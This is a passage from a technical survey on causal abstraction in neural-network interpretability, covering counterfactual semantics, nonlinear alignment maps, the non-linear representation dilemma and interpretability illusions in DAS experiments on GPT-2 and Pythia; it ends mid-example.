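Rosella and Sprenger object to imaging because it can give a probability outside the range set by the separate interventions. In a version of the example where both the soldiers and their shots are unreliable, the prisoner lives with probability 0.598 if we stop one soldier and 0.9 if we stop both. Rosella and Sprenger's own average is about 0.64, while imaging gives between 0.56 and 0.58. The objection depends on whether stopping one soldier, X, also requires the other, Y, to fire. If it doesn't, Y may also fail to fire, which raises the prisoner's chances. If it does, the probabilities are 0.5 for stopping either soldier alone and 0.9 for stopping both, and the imaging answer lies within that range.

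Lassiter, in *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals*, argues that the first half of a conditional often doesn't specify which intervention to make. Albert Einstein remarked that if he were not a physicist, he would probably be a musician. An intervention could make Einstein a musician, but "not a physicist" covers every other occupation. If the remark had to hold for every way of making him not a physicist, it would be false, because one way is to make him a barber.

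Lassiter weights each way by how likely it is to occur, given what we know about the causes. Suppose the captain fails to signal 1% of the time and each soldier fails to fire after a signal 10% of the time. Given that the soldiers did not both fire, the chance that neither did is about 10%, so the prisoner would probably still have died. That 10% is about twice the figure under Pearl's policy, because Lassiter also allows for the captain not signaling. If the captain withholds the signal half the time, Lassiter's formula gives a chance of about 0.15 that the prisoner would still have died, although the paper reports 0.28. Under Pearl's policy the chance stays at 18/19, because the captain did signal on this occasion.

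We know nothing about how anyone sets the two switches, so under Lassiter's method the three ways they could fail to both be up are equally likely. The light is off in two of them, so "If they were not both up, the light would be off" has probability 2/3. This may explain why so many people called the sentence indeterminate.

### Changing only the exogenous variables

Vandenburgh's *Causal Models and the Logic of Counterfactuals* leaves the model's equations intact and intervenes only on exogenous variables. A conditional is true if its consequent holds after every minimal change to these variables that makes its antecedent true. If the antecedent is already true, no change is needed, so modus ponens holds.

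In the firing squad example, if the captain's decision is the only exogenous variable, the only way to keep the soldiers from both firing is for the captain not to signal. Then neither soldier fires, so "the prisoner would have lived" is true. If we add an exogenous variable for each soldier's refusal to obey, three minimal changes would keep them from both firing. The prisoner dies under two of these, so the sentence is false. Vandenburgh accepts this dependence on the choice of exogenous variables and uses it to explain why people who picture a situation differently disagree about counterfactuals.

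For a neural network, the exogenous variable is the input, so this method only lets us change the input and never produces an off-distribution state. However, a new input changes many activations at once, so a change in the output may not be due to the activation we care about. Vandenburgh discusses a similar mistake in economics, where someone infers the effect of lower interest rates from the conditions in which central banks usually lower them. The remedy is to add an exogenous variable that can override the interest rate directly and is otherwise switched off. If we add such a switch to every activation, we return to ordinary interventions and must again decide which switches to use.

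In *An event algebra for causal counterfactuals*, Wysocki identifies an event with all the ways of bringing it about and keeps them in one model, using "semaphore" interventions that change several variables in coordination. For the firing squad, the intervention has to rule out both soldiers firing while leaving the other three combinations open. The models allow several possible outcomes without giving them probabilities, so the natural verdict is that the prisoner might have lived and might have died, which describes the ambiguity accurately but doesn't remove it.

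| How we handle "the soldiers had not both fired" | "The prisoner would have lived" |
|---|---|
| Stop X, stop Y and stop both, and require the same result each time | False |
| Average the three, with less weight for removing more dependencies | 1/7, or about 0.14 |
| Choose among the three at random, given that the captain signaled | 1/19, or about 0.05 |
| Weight the three by likelihood, allowing that the captain may not have signaled | About 0.10 |
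| Change exogenous variables, with only the captain's decision available | True |
| Change exogenous variables, with the soldiers' refusals also available | False |

The differences come from different rules about what to change and what to leave alone, not from disagreement about how the firing squad works. A researcher who edits a network has to make the same choices.

### Causal models with constraints

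Beckers and colleagues propose models that make those choices explicit. Halpern and Hitchcock's rule against logically related variables excludes total cholesterol from any list of variables that contains all its parts. A causal model with constraints allows a list to include both the total and all its parts by adding a set of permitted states to the signature and the equations. For cholesterol, these are the states in which the parts add up to the total. Beckers and colleagues also mention other constraints, such as "X and Y are both positive or both negative".

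In these models, a variable can lack an equation and get its value from the constraint alone. Suppose the patient's diet determines LDL and HDL, while the total has no equation. If we set the total to 180 and do nothing else, there is no solution, because the diet still fixes the parts at levels that add up to 200. Any claim about the result would then be vacuously true. So Beckers and colleagues introduce an operation that disconnects a variable from its equation and lets the constraint determine it:

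- disc(LDL), total ← 180 lowers LDL to 130 and leaves HDL at 50.
- disc(HDL), total ← 180 lowers HDL to 30 and leaves LDL at 150.
- disc(LDL, HDL), total ← 180 allows any two levels that add up to 180.

Only the third is ambiguous. According to one of the axioms, a claim holds after we disconnect some variables exactly when it holds for every way of setting them. Any setting that violates the constraint has no solution, so it cannot be a counterexample to the claim. As in Briggs's account, an ambiguous intervention supports a conclusion only if every permitted way of carrying it out leads to that conclusion.

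Even a primitive event can be ambiguous when variables constrain one another. Beckers and colleagues describe a point in the plane by its coordinates X and Y, and also by its distance R from the origin and its angle θ. Suppose the point is (3, 4), so R is 5, and we set X to 4. If we keep Y fixed, the point moves to (4, 4) and R rises to about 5.7. If we keep θ fixed, the point moves to about (4, 5.3) and R rises to about 6.7. If we keep R fixed, the point moves to (4, 3). All three are ways to set X to 4, and the effect on R depends on what else we hold fixed.

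When variables are given as a list, it is easy to miss that setting one of them also means choosing what to hold fixed. Setting X to 4 keeps Y fixed if the list is (X, Y), but keeps θ fixed if the list is (X, θ).

### Two lists for "same sign"

We can now put h1, h2 and s = h1·h2 in one model, where s is +1 if the signs agree and −1 if they differ. The input determines h1 and h2, and the constraint determines s. In a run with h1 = +1 and h2 = −1, y is 0 and z is 1. We then set s to +1. If we disconnect h2 from the input, the constraint changes h2 to +1, and the state is (+1, +1). If we disconnect h1 instead, h1 changes to −1, and the state is (−1, −1). The output y changes to 1 either way. But z, which depends on the sign of h1, stays at 1 in the first case and changes to 0 in the second.

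These two interventions correspond to two lists of variables, (s, h1) and (s, h2). Each is a nonlinear re-description of the hidden state. On the first list, swapping s keeps the base value of h1 and computes the new h2 as s·h1. On the second, it keeps h2 and computes the new h1 as s·h2. No single direction could get y right in more than 12 of the 16 pairs of base and source, but both of these lists get it right in all 16:

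| List | What the swap of s keeps | What it may change | y right | y and z right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (s, h1) | h1 | h2 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| (s, h2) | h2 | h1 | 16 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

The difference in the last column comes from the 8 pairs in which base and source have different values of s. In these pairs, the swap on the second list reverses h1, and z changes with it.

The variable s divides the four states into the same two groups on both lists, so one can read its value from a hidden state without knowing which list is being used. But intervening on s requires knowing the list, because the other variable on it determines which state in the new group the network ends up in. Apart from relabeling values, (s, h1) and (s, h2) are the only lists that describe the four states by s and one other two-valued variable. Larger networks usually allow many more choices for the other variable.

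An interchange intervention doesn't remove this ambiguity. The source run supplies a value for s, and the list determines how to combine that value with the base. If the algorithm we are testing has variables for both agreement and the sign of h1, it predicts that swapping agreement leaves z unchanged, so the second list fails. If agreement is its only variable and y its only output, both lists achieve perfect IIA. Training a nonlinear map on that test would therefore give no reason to prefer one companion to the other.

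The choice can matter even more if the units take real values. Suppose neither unit is ever exactly 0, and use their product p = h1·h2 in place of s. Take a base with h1 = 2 and h2 = −0.1, and a source with p = 4. We can set p to 4 by keeping h1 and changing h2 to 2, or by keeping h2 and changing h1 to −40. Both edits make y = 1, but the second moves a unit much further and also changes z.

Some side effects may also be unavoidable. If the network had a third output for the sign of h2, the list (s, h1) would preserve z but change the new output, while (s, h2) would do the opposite. No list could preserve both, because making two different signs agree requires changing at least one of them.

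### When the ambiguity is harmless

The choice of method does not matter if every way of making the fact true has the same effect on the output in question. We can follow the instruction "Set the signs to agree" in more than one way, but the effect on y is the same because y depends only on whether they agree. Similarly, we can tell a bird's keeper to show the bird something red without specifying the shade if the bird pecks at every red target. The same instructions are inadequate if we want to know about z, or about a bird that pecks only at scarlet.

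If a cell of low-level variables stands for one high-level variable, constructive abstraction requires every state of the cell that means "the signs agree" to have the effects that the algorithm predicts for agreement. Researchers can look for violations by drawing several sources with the same high-level value and checking that the output is the same each time. If we copy both units in the same-sign network, this check succeeds for y and fails for z. A test that records only y would miss the failure, so anyone who claims that an ambiguity is harmless has to specify which outputs the claim covers.

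If the effects differ only slightly, it may be enough to report their range. Pearl discusses this proposal for disjunctive actions, in which the probability of an outcome after "do x2 or x3" lies between its probability after "do x2" and its probability after "do x3". For "make the signs agree", the probability of y = 1 is 1 however the signs are made to agree, but the range for z = 1 runs from 0 to 1, which provides no information.

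An average over the ways of making a fact true is useful when it matches a policy that someone will follow. A city that encourages people to exercise for 30 minutes a day may want to know the average effect of the exercise its residents choose, and it can measure that without separating walkers from swimmers. But the result may not hold in a city where people choose differently. Interchange interventions with randomly chosen sources have the same limitation. Suppose we make the two units' signs agree by copying both values from a random source in which they agree. If 90% of those sources are (+1, +1), z will be 1 after 90% of the interventions. In a dataset where 90% are (−1, −1), z will be 1 after only 10% of them, although the network and the instruction are unchanged.

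## Why unrestricted alignment maps prove too much

The coordinates (s, h1) make "the signs agree" an ordinary variable, which no rotation can do. One might therefore try a nonlinear alignment map whenever a rotation doesn't find a variable in a trained network. Such a map can rearrange the space of hidden states in any way, as long as the activations can always be recovered from the new coordinates.

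If we allow every invertible map, some map nearly always works. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions many networks come close to meeting, any algorithm that gives the right outputs then matches any network that solves the task. We therefore learn almost nothing from a match that we did not already know from the network's answers.

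### The five assumptions

A match here means that every interchange intervention gives the output the algorithm predicts, including interventions that swap several variables at once. The map may re-describe the hidden layers but must leave the input and output as they are. The proof assumes that:

1. The possible inputs are countable, so one could write them in a list, even if the list never ends. Texts and digital images meet this condition.
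2. Every layer is injective, which means that two different inputs never produce the same hidden state.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For any answer, some hidden state at that layer makes the network give it, without a tie.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have its own neuron, in an order that fits the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
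5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption is the least obvious, since a ReLU unit turns every negative number into zero and could give two inputs the same hidden state. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights is injective with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. They also checked 1,280,000 inputs to a small trained network and found no two identical hidden states, then repeated the check with ten random seeds and got the same result. The third assumption can also fail, because some language models can never rank certain tokens first, but this seems to be rare in practice.

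### A map written by hand

The same-sign network is small enough to show how the proof works. One algorithm that the network clearly does not use first computes M, which is 1 if both signs are negative and 0 otherwise. It then outputs y = 1 if M = 1 or both input signs are positive, and z = 1 if the first sign is positive. These outputs are right for all four inputs, but the network computes y from the product h1·h2 and never checks separately for two negatives.

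Each input has its own hidden state, so we can number the states (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) from 1 to 4. Suppose the alignment map sends state n to (n, n). The first coordinate represents M, where 4 means M = 1 and any other number means M = 0. The second coordinate is not used for M and retains the number of the base input.

Swapping the first coordinate from the source (−1, −1) into the base (1, −1) gives (4, 2). No input has these coordinates, so we can still choose which hidden state they describe. The algorithm predicts y = 1, because M is now 1, and z = 1, because the first sign in the base is positive. We therefore assign (4, 2) to a hidden state with two positive units, such as (5, 5). We make a choice like this for every swap, and each cell of the table gives the resulting hidden state.

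| Base | Source (1, 1) | Source (1, −1) | Source (−1, 1) | Source (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 3) | (4, 4) |
| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (1, −1) | (3, −3) | (5, 5) |
| (−1, 1) | (−2, 2) | (−3, 3) | (−1, 1) | (−2, −2) |
| (−1, −1) | (−4, 4) | (−5, 5) | (−6, 6) | (−1, −1) |

All 16 hidden states are different, so the map is invertible on them, and we can pair off the rest of the plane in any one-to-one way. Both y and z are correct in all 16 swaps. By this test, the network has a variable for "both signs are negative". A different table would give it a variable for "both signs are positive". Requiring the map to be smooth would not rule this out, because a smooth invertible deformation of the plane can carry any 16 points to any other 16.

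The general proof does the same thing layer by layer. Because the inputs are countable, each one can have its own real number in every coordinate, and unused hidden states always remain for the swaps. Injectivity ensures that a hidden state identifies its input. The third assumption guarantees a hidden state for each predicted output, and the spare neuron records the base. The fifth assumption covers runs without a swap, in which the map has no effect.

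Twelve of the 16 swaps end in an off-distribution state, and whoever writes the table chooses which one. Swaps of s in the coordinates (s, h1) always end in one of the four states that inputs produce. If we required every map's swaps to do so, no map could align M, because the four states would have to form a grid. A two-by-two grid puts two states under each value of the first coordinate, but M = 1 in only one state. In a grid with a single row or column, a swap would either replace the whole state or change nothing.

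### Trained maps and untrained networks

A map that exists in principle may be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity. They began with the matching task, in which the answer is "true" if both pairs of objects match or neither does. Their network had three hidden layers of 16 units and answered over 99% of questions correctly. They compared three kinds of map, which were sets of neurons, rotations (strictly, orthogonal matrices, which also allow reflections) and a reversible network. The reversible network is nonlinear. It repeatedly computes a learned function of one half of the state and adds the result to the other half, so subtraction undoes each step. They trained the maps on 1.28 million swaps and measured IIA on 10,000 new ones.

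The first algorithm tested has a variable for whether each pair matches. A second has a variable only for the first pair. With rotations, IIA for both was much lower in the third layer, as in the original DAS study. With a ten-layer reversible map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer of the network. The lower IIA with rotations therefore does not show that the network has discarded the two relations by layer three. The reversible map might have recomputed them from whatever information about the input remained, so its success does not show that the network still uses them.

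A third algorithm copies the first object into its variable and does the rest in one step. Its IIA stayed near chance (50%) under all three kinds of map. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training set to 1,000 swaps, the reversible map reached over 99% accuracy on those swaps. With the full 1.28 million, its training accuracy never exceeded 55%, so it could apparently memorize only a small training set. Distances between hidden states help explain why. In the third layer, the closest states from inputs that agreed on both comparisons were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest from inputs that disagreed on at least one were about 0.015 apart. Under the theorem, any difference between two states makes them distinct, however small, but a trained map has to tell them apart.

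The reversible map also achieved over 80% IIA on the first algorithm in networks with random weights, which had not learned the task. Simpler maps gradually reached similar IIA as training went on.

The second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of language models, and a task called indirect object identification. In one example, the model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango, then has to complete a sentence in which Kristi gives it to someone. The correct completion is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and it picks the second name for ABAB and the first name for ABBA. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in the middle layer of four models with 31 to 410 million parameters.

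Only the two larger models learned the task, but the reversible map reached perfect IIA in untrained models of every size. After full training, the two small models still could not do the task, and their IIA was somewhat lower. The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA from the start. Rotations came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's performance on the task.

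The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover these untrained models. They can pass anyway because IIA measures only the altered runs. In the table above, none of the 12 swaps between different inputs ends in one of the four ordinary states, so all 12 could succeed even if the network answered every ordinary input wrongly. In an untrained Pythia model, the hidden state still contains the names and their order, and a map trained on a million swaps can learn the task itself.

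The most worrying experiment for ordinary practice used trained networks whose algorithm the researchers had chosen. Let P, Q and R each represent whether one of three pairs of objects matches. The network has to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", which is logically equivalent to "Q and (P or R)". One algorithm has variables for "P and Q" and "Q and R", and the other has variables for Q and "P or R". These are different ways to get the answer. For example, if "P and Q" and "Q and R" are both false, Q could be either true or false.

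Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the first algorithm's variables in chosen neurons of its second layer, and another to do the same for the second algorithm. With rotations, the built-in algorithm fit each network perfectly, while the other algorithm had an IIA of about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second. With the more flexible reversible map, both algorithms fit both networks almost perfectly, so the results no longer showed which algorithm the researchers had built in.

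### New inputs as a test

The proof guarantees only that a map exists. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that this map is an extreme form of overfitting, since it depends on perfect knowledge of the network and of every swap. Our table has the same weakness. If we gave the same-sign network a fifth input with its own hidden state, we could not use the table to determine where swaps with that input should end, and we would have to fill in a new row and column.

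Testing on new data is therefore a natural constraint, but its strength depends on how much the test data differ from the training data. In the main Pythia experiment, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for testing, the reversible map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. It still fit the trained version perfectly, and a rotation did reasonably well.

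This is good evidence that the first map for the untrained model had memorized facts about particular names. Testing on new names distinguished a network that had learned the task from an untrained one, but testing on new sentences did not. But the 80% IIA in untrained matching networks and the nearly perfect fit of the wrong algorithm for P, Q and R were also measured on new inputs. Nobody can say in advance which kind of new input will expose a bad map. The researcher has to decide what the explanation should cover and test it on cases that differ from the training data in the respects that matter.

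### What implementation requires

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and take it into account in defining what it means to implement an algorithm. They choose a class of permitted re-descriptions, such as all rotations or all invertible functions. A network implements an algorithm relative to that class if some re-description in the class gives a list of variables on which the algorithm is a constructive abstraction. The claim that a network implements an algorithm is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the class, and the theorem shows what happens when every re-description is permitted.

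The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is good enough, implementing a computation becomes trivial. David Chalmers replied that a physical system implements a computation only if the system's parts stand in the same causal relations as the computation's parts. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the new theorem about unrestricted alignment maps as a stronger triviality argument, because it applies even to accounts that require such a causal match.

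Their circuit for the matching task shows how allowing a wide class of alignment maps can make an unused unit count as a cause. Unit d1 records whether the first pair matches. Unit d2 computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies d2, so d1 has no effect on the output. But suppose we replace d2 with a variable for whether d1 and d2 agree, which is true exactly when the second pair matches. Described with d1 and this new variable, the circuit follows the algorithm that checks each pair and compares the results, and d1 becomes a cause of the answer. Setting "the first pair matches" to false then requires setting d1 to 0 and also rewiring d2 so that it gives 1 exactly when the second pair differs.

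Many people would deny that this circuit really compares two relations. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this intuition is about good explanation, not implementation. The re-description gives perfect control over the circuit, which is about as much as we could ask for on one fixed set of inputs. But we usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training. If we say that a child who can do the matching task with shapes and faces compares two relations, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too, as long as they can tell up from down. If they fail, the variable we found represented at most sameness among a few kinds of object.

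An algorithm helps with such predictions only if the system can apply the same variables to new cases. This is more likely if the variables correspond to structures the system relies on, which is one reason to prefer linear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard do not require linearity, and they expect the right class of maps to vary with the kind of system and task.

Separating implementation from explanation is useful, but it means that perfect IIA under a wide class of maps supports only the weaker claim, that the network implements the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard also make the maps sound harder to find than they were. They report that even multilayered reversible networks could not learn them, but this is true only for the algorithm that copies the first object. The maps for the other algorithms could be learned, so difficulty of learning does not rule them out.

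### Limits on complexity

Researchers had a similar dispute about probes. A powerful probe can learn to compute a property from a hidden state even if the network never does, while a weak one can miss information that the network uses. Proposed remedies included checking how well the same probe memorizes arbitrary labels, reporting its accuracy together with its complexity, and measuring how short a description of the labels the probe allows. According to Sutter and colleagues, the dispute was never resolved, and alignment maps have revived it.

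The control for memorization carries over most directly. Researchers can fit the same kind of map to an untrained network, or to a rival algorithm, and measure how much lower its IIA is. In the main Pythia experiment, where the training and test sentences shared names, the reversible map did no better on trained models than on untrained ones, and hardly any better on the right algorithm for P, Q and R than on the wrong one. With rotations, both differences were clear. A high IIA from a nonlinear map is weak evidence for an algorithm unless the study includes such a control.

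Because the success of rotations followed Pythia's own progress, Sutter and colleagues are inclined to think that the model stores the order of the names linearly, but they say that they cannot justify this inference formally. They also note that rotations sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task. Later experiments in *Parasite Features* produced false matches under linear maps as well.

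Limiting the complexity of alignment maps can also exclude the correct explanation of a network. In the same-sign network, rotations cannot isolate whether the signs agree, but one multiplication can. A limit that permits one multiplication but no more needs a justification, which will depend on how we measure complexity. A product is simple to write as a formula, but a ReLU network can only approximate it over a range of real values. The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps may miss what the network does, while unrestricted maps make every algorithm fit.

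*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three other safeguards against maps that are complicated enough to pass any test, and describes them as only partial. The algorithm's variables must correspond to separate groups of low-level variables, tests should penalize maps that ignore a real causal influence, and researchers should intervene on several variables at once. The first safeguard works if the groups consist of the network's original variables. But if we may re-describe the network beforehand, the theorem's map also produces separate groups. The theorem also covers simultaneous swaps, so intervening on several variables at once can expose a badly trained map but not the one in the proof.

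### Keeping blocks intact

Another way to constrain maps is to ask which re-descriptions are harmless. The theorem of Zaghw and colleagues described earlier shows that invertible changes within one variable's block are always harmless, however complicated, but changes that mix blocks may not be. So complexity alone does not make a map suspicious. The map in our table is suspicious because each of its coordinates depends on both h1 and h2.

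The result is useful because some learning methods come with a guarantee of this kind. Identifiability theory studies when a learned representation recovers the factors that generated the data. A representation is block-identifiable if it recovers each group, or block, of factors as a whole, although the coordinates within a block may differ between training runs. For example, an additive decoder passes each block through a separate network and adds up the results. If the data were generated this way and some further conditions hold, the blocks are determined except for their order and invertible changes within them. Zaghw and colleagues show that these differences cannot change what an intervention on a whole block means.

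This settles the choice of map only if we know the blocks, which the theorem takes as given, along with the concept that each one stands for and an exact abstraction that connects them. Methods that identify blocks recover factors behind the data, but a network may compute its answer from something else. The rule also doesn't help with complex facts. If the blocks of the same-sign network are h1 and h2, then s mixes them just as the coordinates in our table do, so a researcher who rejects every map that mixes neurons will reject the list (h1, s) along with the table.

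### Several explanations for one network

Even with modest maps, a network can have more than one explanation, as the lists (h1, h2) and (h1, s) showed. Some researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network, while others first isolate a circuit and then interpret it. Maxime Méloux and colleagues, cited in Sun and Toneva's *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), found that neither approach leads to a unique answer, because one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. Sutter and colleagues add that the same algorithm can align with different subspaces of a single network.

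A ban on complicated maps would exclude our table, but it would not exclude two simple alignments that both pass every swap. Choosing between them is a separate difficulty from the theorem. More data may help if the alignments predict different results for some intervention or new input. Otherwise the researcher has to choose on other grounds, such as simplicity, or report both.

Sun and Toneva try to avoid the choice by asking only whether two networks share an algorithm, without identifying it. They make variants of each network by altering components that do not matter for the task. They then check whether a network's hidden states are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network, where closeness means how well a linear map turns one set of states into the other. The score is near 1 if the variant is closer only about half the time, and 0 if it is always closer.

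One test of the measure used six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list and two count. Each algorithm had 100 networks, all at least 96% accurate. Scores were high between networks with the same algorithm, and averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Another test compared language models on indirect object identification, where earlier studies had found that Pythia and GPT-2 models use different circuits. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

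These results show that networks with the same outputs can differ internally in ways that a restricted comparison detects. Under Sun and Toneva's principle, two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. If implementation allowed every invertible map, all correct algorithms for a task, such as sorting and counting, would be equivalent on networks that meet the five assumptions. The measure avoids this by comparing hidden states only through linear maps, but it could therefore miss a shared algorithm that two networks encode in different nonlinear ways.

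## Interventions that create the connection they report

Requiring alignment maps to be linear rules out arbitrary tables of hidden states, but not false matches. A swap along a single direction can link two unrelated parts of a network, and the output then changes just as a wrong algorithm predicts.

### A verb that seems to follow gender

An example with two units is enough to show this. It follows a thought experiment by Sutter and colleagues in *Parasite Features*, with invented numbers. The unit g is 1 if the subject of a sentence is feminine and −1 if masculine, and nothing later in the network uses it. The unit n stores grammatical number, and the network writes a plural verb if n is above zero. We use only singular subjects, such as "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter", so n is always −0.5 and the verb is always "is".

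We can also test the absurd hypothesis that gender controls the number of the verb. If it were true, putting the woman's gender into the man's sentence should change "is" to "are", and the opposite swap should give "is". We swap along w = (1, 1)/√2, the direction halfway between the two units, so the new state is b + ((s − b)·w)w, as in DAS.

- With the man as base and the woman as source, s − b is (2, 0), and its component along w is (1, 1). The state changes from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), and the verb is plural.
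- With the woman as base and the man as source, the component is (−1, −1). The state changes from (1, −0.5) to (0, −1.5), and the verb is singular.

If base and source have the same gender, their states are identical and the swap does nothing. So if we require same-gender swaps to leave the verb unchanged, all four swaps succeed, even though the network never uses gender to choose the verb. The difference in g determines how far the state moves along w, and any movement along w also changes n.

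The hypothesis, read literally, predicts "are" for every sentence about a woman, including swaps from one woman to another and unaltered runs. The network writes "is" in all these cases, so comparing its ordinary outputs with the algorithm's is enough to reject the hypothesis. A false match is more dangerous when the algorithm predicts the ordinary outputs correctly.

### Disconnected and dormant directions

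Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this kind of result an interpretability illusion. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. Its hidden units h1, h2 and h3 have the values x, 0 and x, and its output is 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3, so x reaches the output only through h3. They call h1 disconnected because it varies with the input but cannot affect the output, and h2 dormant because it could affect the output but is 0 on every input.

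Suppose the base is x = 1 and the source is x = 5. Swapping in the source's value of h3 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves h3 alone and gives the state (3, 2, 1). The output is still 2·2 + 1 = 5, because the swap uses the difference in h1 between the base and the source to activate h2.

Makelov's team looked for this in a trained model, GPT-2 Small, using indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the name that has not been repeated. Earlier research found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this record to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little. The team used DAS to learn one direction among the inner units of this MLP and another in the hidden state after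 the same layer. They tested both on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates.

An MLP's inner units affect the rest of the model only through a matrix that turns 3,072 numbers into 768. At least 2,304 dimensions therefore have no effect on the rest of the model, and these make up the matrix's nullspace. To test a direction, one can split it into a part inside the nullspace and a remainder, then swap activations along the remainder alone. If the direction works only by activating something dormant, most of the effect should disappear. Every part of the hidden state can affect some later component, so there the team counted a dimension as disconnected if the three main name-copying heads could not read it.

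The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's log-odds for the correct name over the wrong one. A reduction of more than 100% means that, on average, the swap made the wrong name more likely than the correct one.

| What the team swapped | Preference removed | Model gave the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
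| All inner units of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction in the hidden state passes, but the one in the MLP fails. Swapping the entire MLP even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The team also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction, which had an even stronger effect. They expect such directions in any MLP between two components that communicate through the hidden state. The MLP's inner units will vary with what the earlier component wrote, and some combination of them will push the hidden state in the direction the later component reads.

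Another possible explanation is that the MLP contains two real pathways whose effects cancel, and the swap disturbs only one of them. Makelov and colleagues cannot rule this out for a particular MLP, but they find it implausible that strong pathways would often cancel almost exactly.

They found similar directions in the MLPs of the larger GPT-2 XL, where a swap made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect again disappeared when they removed the disconnected part. They showed that such a swap is roughly equivalent to a known method of editing facts through a small change to one layer's weights. This would explain why other researchers had been able to edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

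### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They argue that even h3, the only unit responsible for the copying in the copying network, fails the nullspace test. The output depends only on 2·h2 + h3, so part of the h3 direction lies in the nullspace. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, a loss of 80% of the effect.

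This counterexample depends on the length of the remaining vector. Makelov's team rescales it to length 1 before swapping. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss even larger, but the calculation gives the opposite result:

| Direction, with base x = 1 and source x = 5 | Full swap | Remainder, not rescaled | Remainder, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| h3 | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

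After rescaling, both h3 and the false direction keep their full effect. The output is a single number, so every direction with any effect has the same remainder, (0, 2, 1) rescaled, and swapping along that remainder replaces the entire output. The test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the matrix has 768 outputs.

The general point behind the counterexample is still correct. The inputs and earlier layers determine how hidden states vary, and this variation can include dimensions that have no effect through the later weights (the nullspace). A faithful direction can therefore overlap with the nullspace, so overlap alone does not show that a direction is false.

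Wu and colleagues also point out that the copying network has more than one correct description. If we rotate h1 and h2 by 45°, the three units contribute x, −x and x to the output. The supposedly false direction is now a unit that carries x, and another unit cancels its contribution. The disagreement is therefore about which re-descriptions to permit. Makelov and colleagues accept this one for the small network, but they reply that the same move in a transformer would mix an MLP's inner units with the hidden state that bypasses it, and these parts seem to do different jobs.

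Wu and colleagues consider the 4.2% result from GPT-2 a failure to find anything. In their own replication, a direction in the hidden state reached an IIA of 70%, while one in the MLP reached only 4%. They add that a log-odds measure can change a lot while the model's answers stay the same. For example, a swap that lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% removes half of the preference but changes no answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to one signal, so three effects of this size together could change the answer.

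The reply is strongest on factual recall, where Makelov's team trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on no others. Such a direction fits the uninteresting algorithm "return the source's answer". But the criticism does not apply to the experiment with names, which tested on new sentences, and the reply does not explain the result with random weights. If DAS finds a direction in an MLP whether or not the MLP has learned anything, finding one is poor evidence that the MLP takes part in the task.

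### Distance from ordinary states

Dormant units are one example of a wider problem with swaps, which produce off-distribution states. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant and colleagues show that these states are hard to avoid. Suppose the ordinary states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes contain the result of every such swap. The team also measured the effects of three common methods, including a version of DAS, and found that all of them moved states away from the ordinary ones.

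Some of these departures are harmless. If later layers use only the sign of a unit, changing its value from 3 to 1 cannot affect the output, even if no input produces a 1 in combination with the other units' values. Others are what the paper calls pernicious, because they activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. The paper's example has a hidden state (a, b, c, d) and three units in the next layer:

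- u1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- u2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)
- u3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

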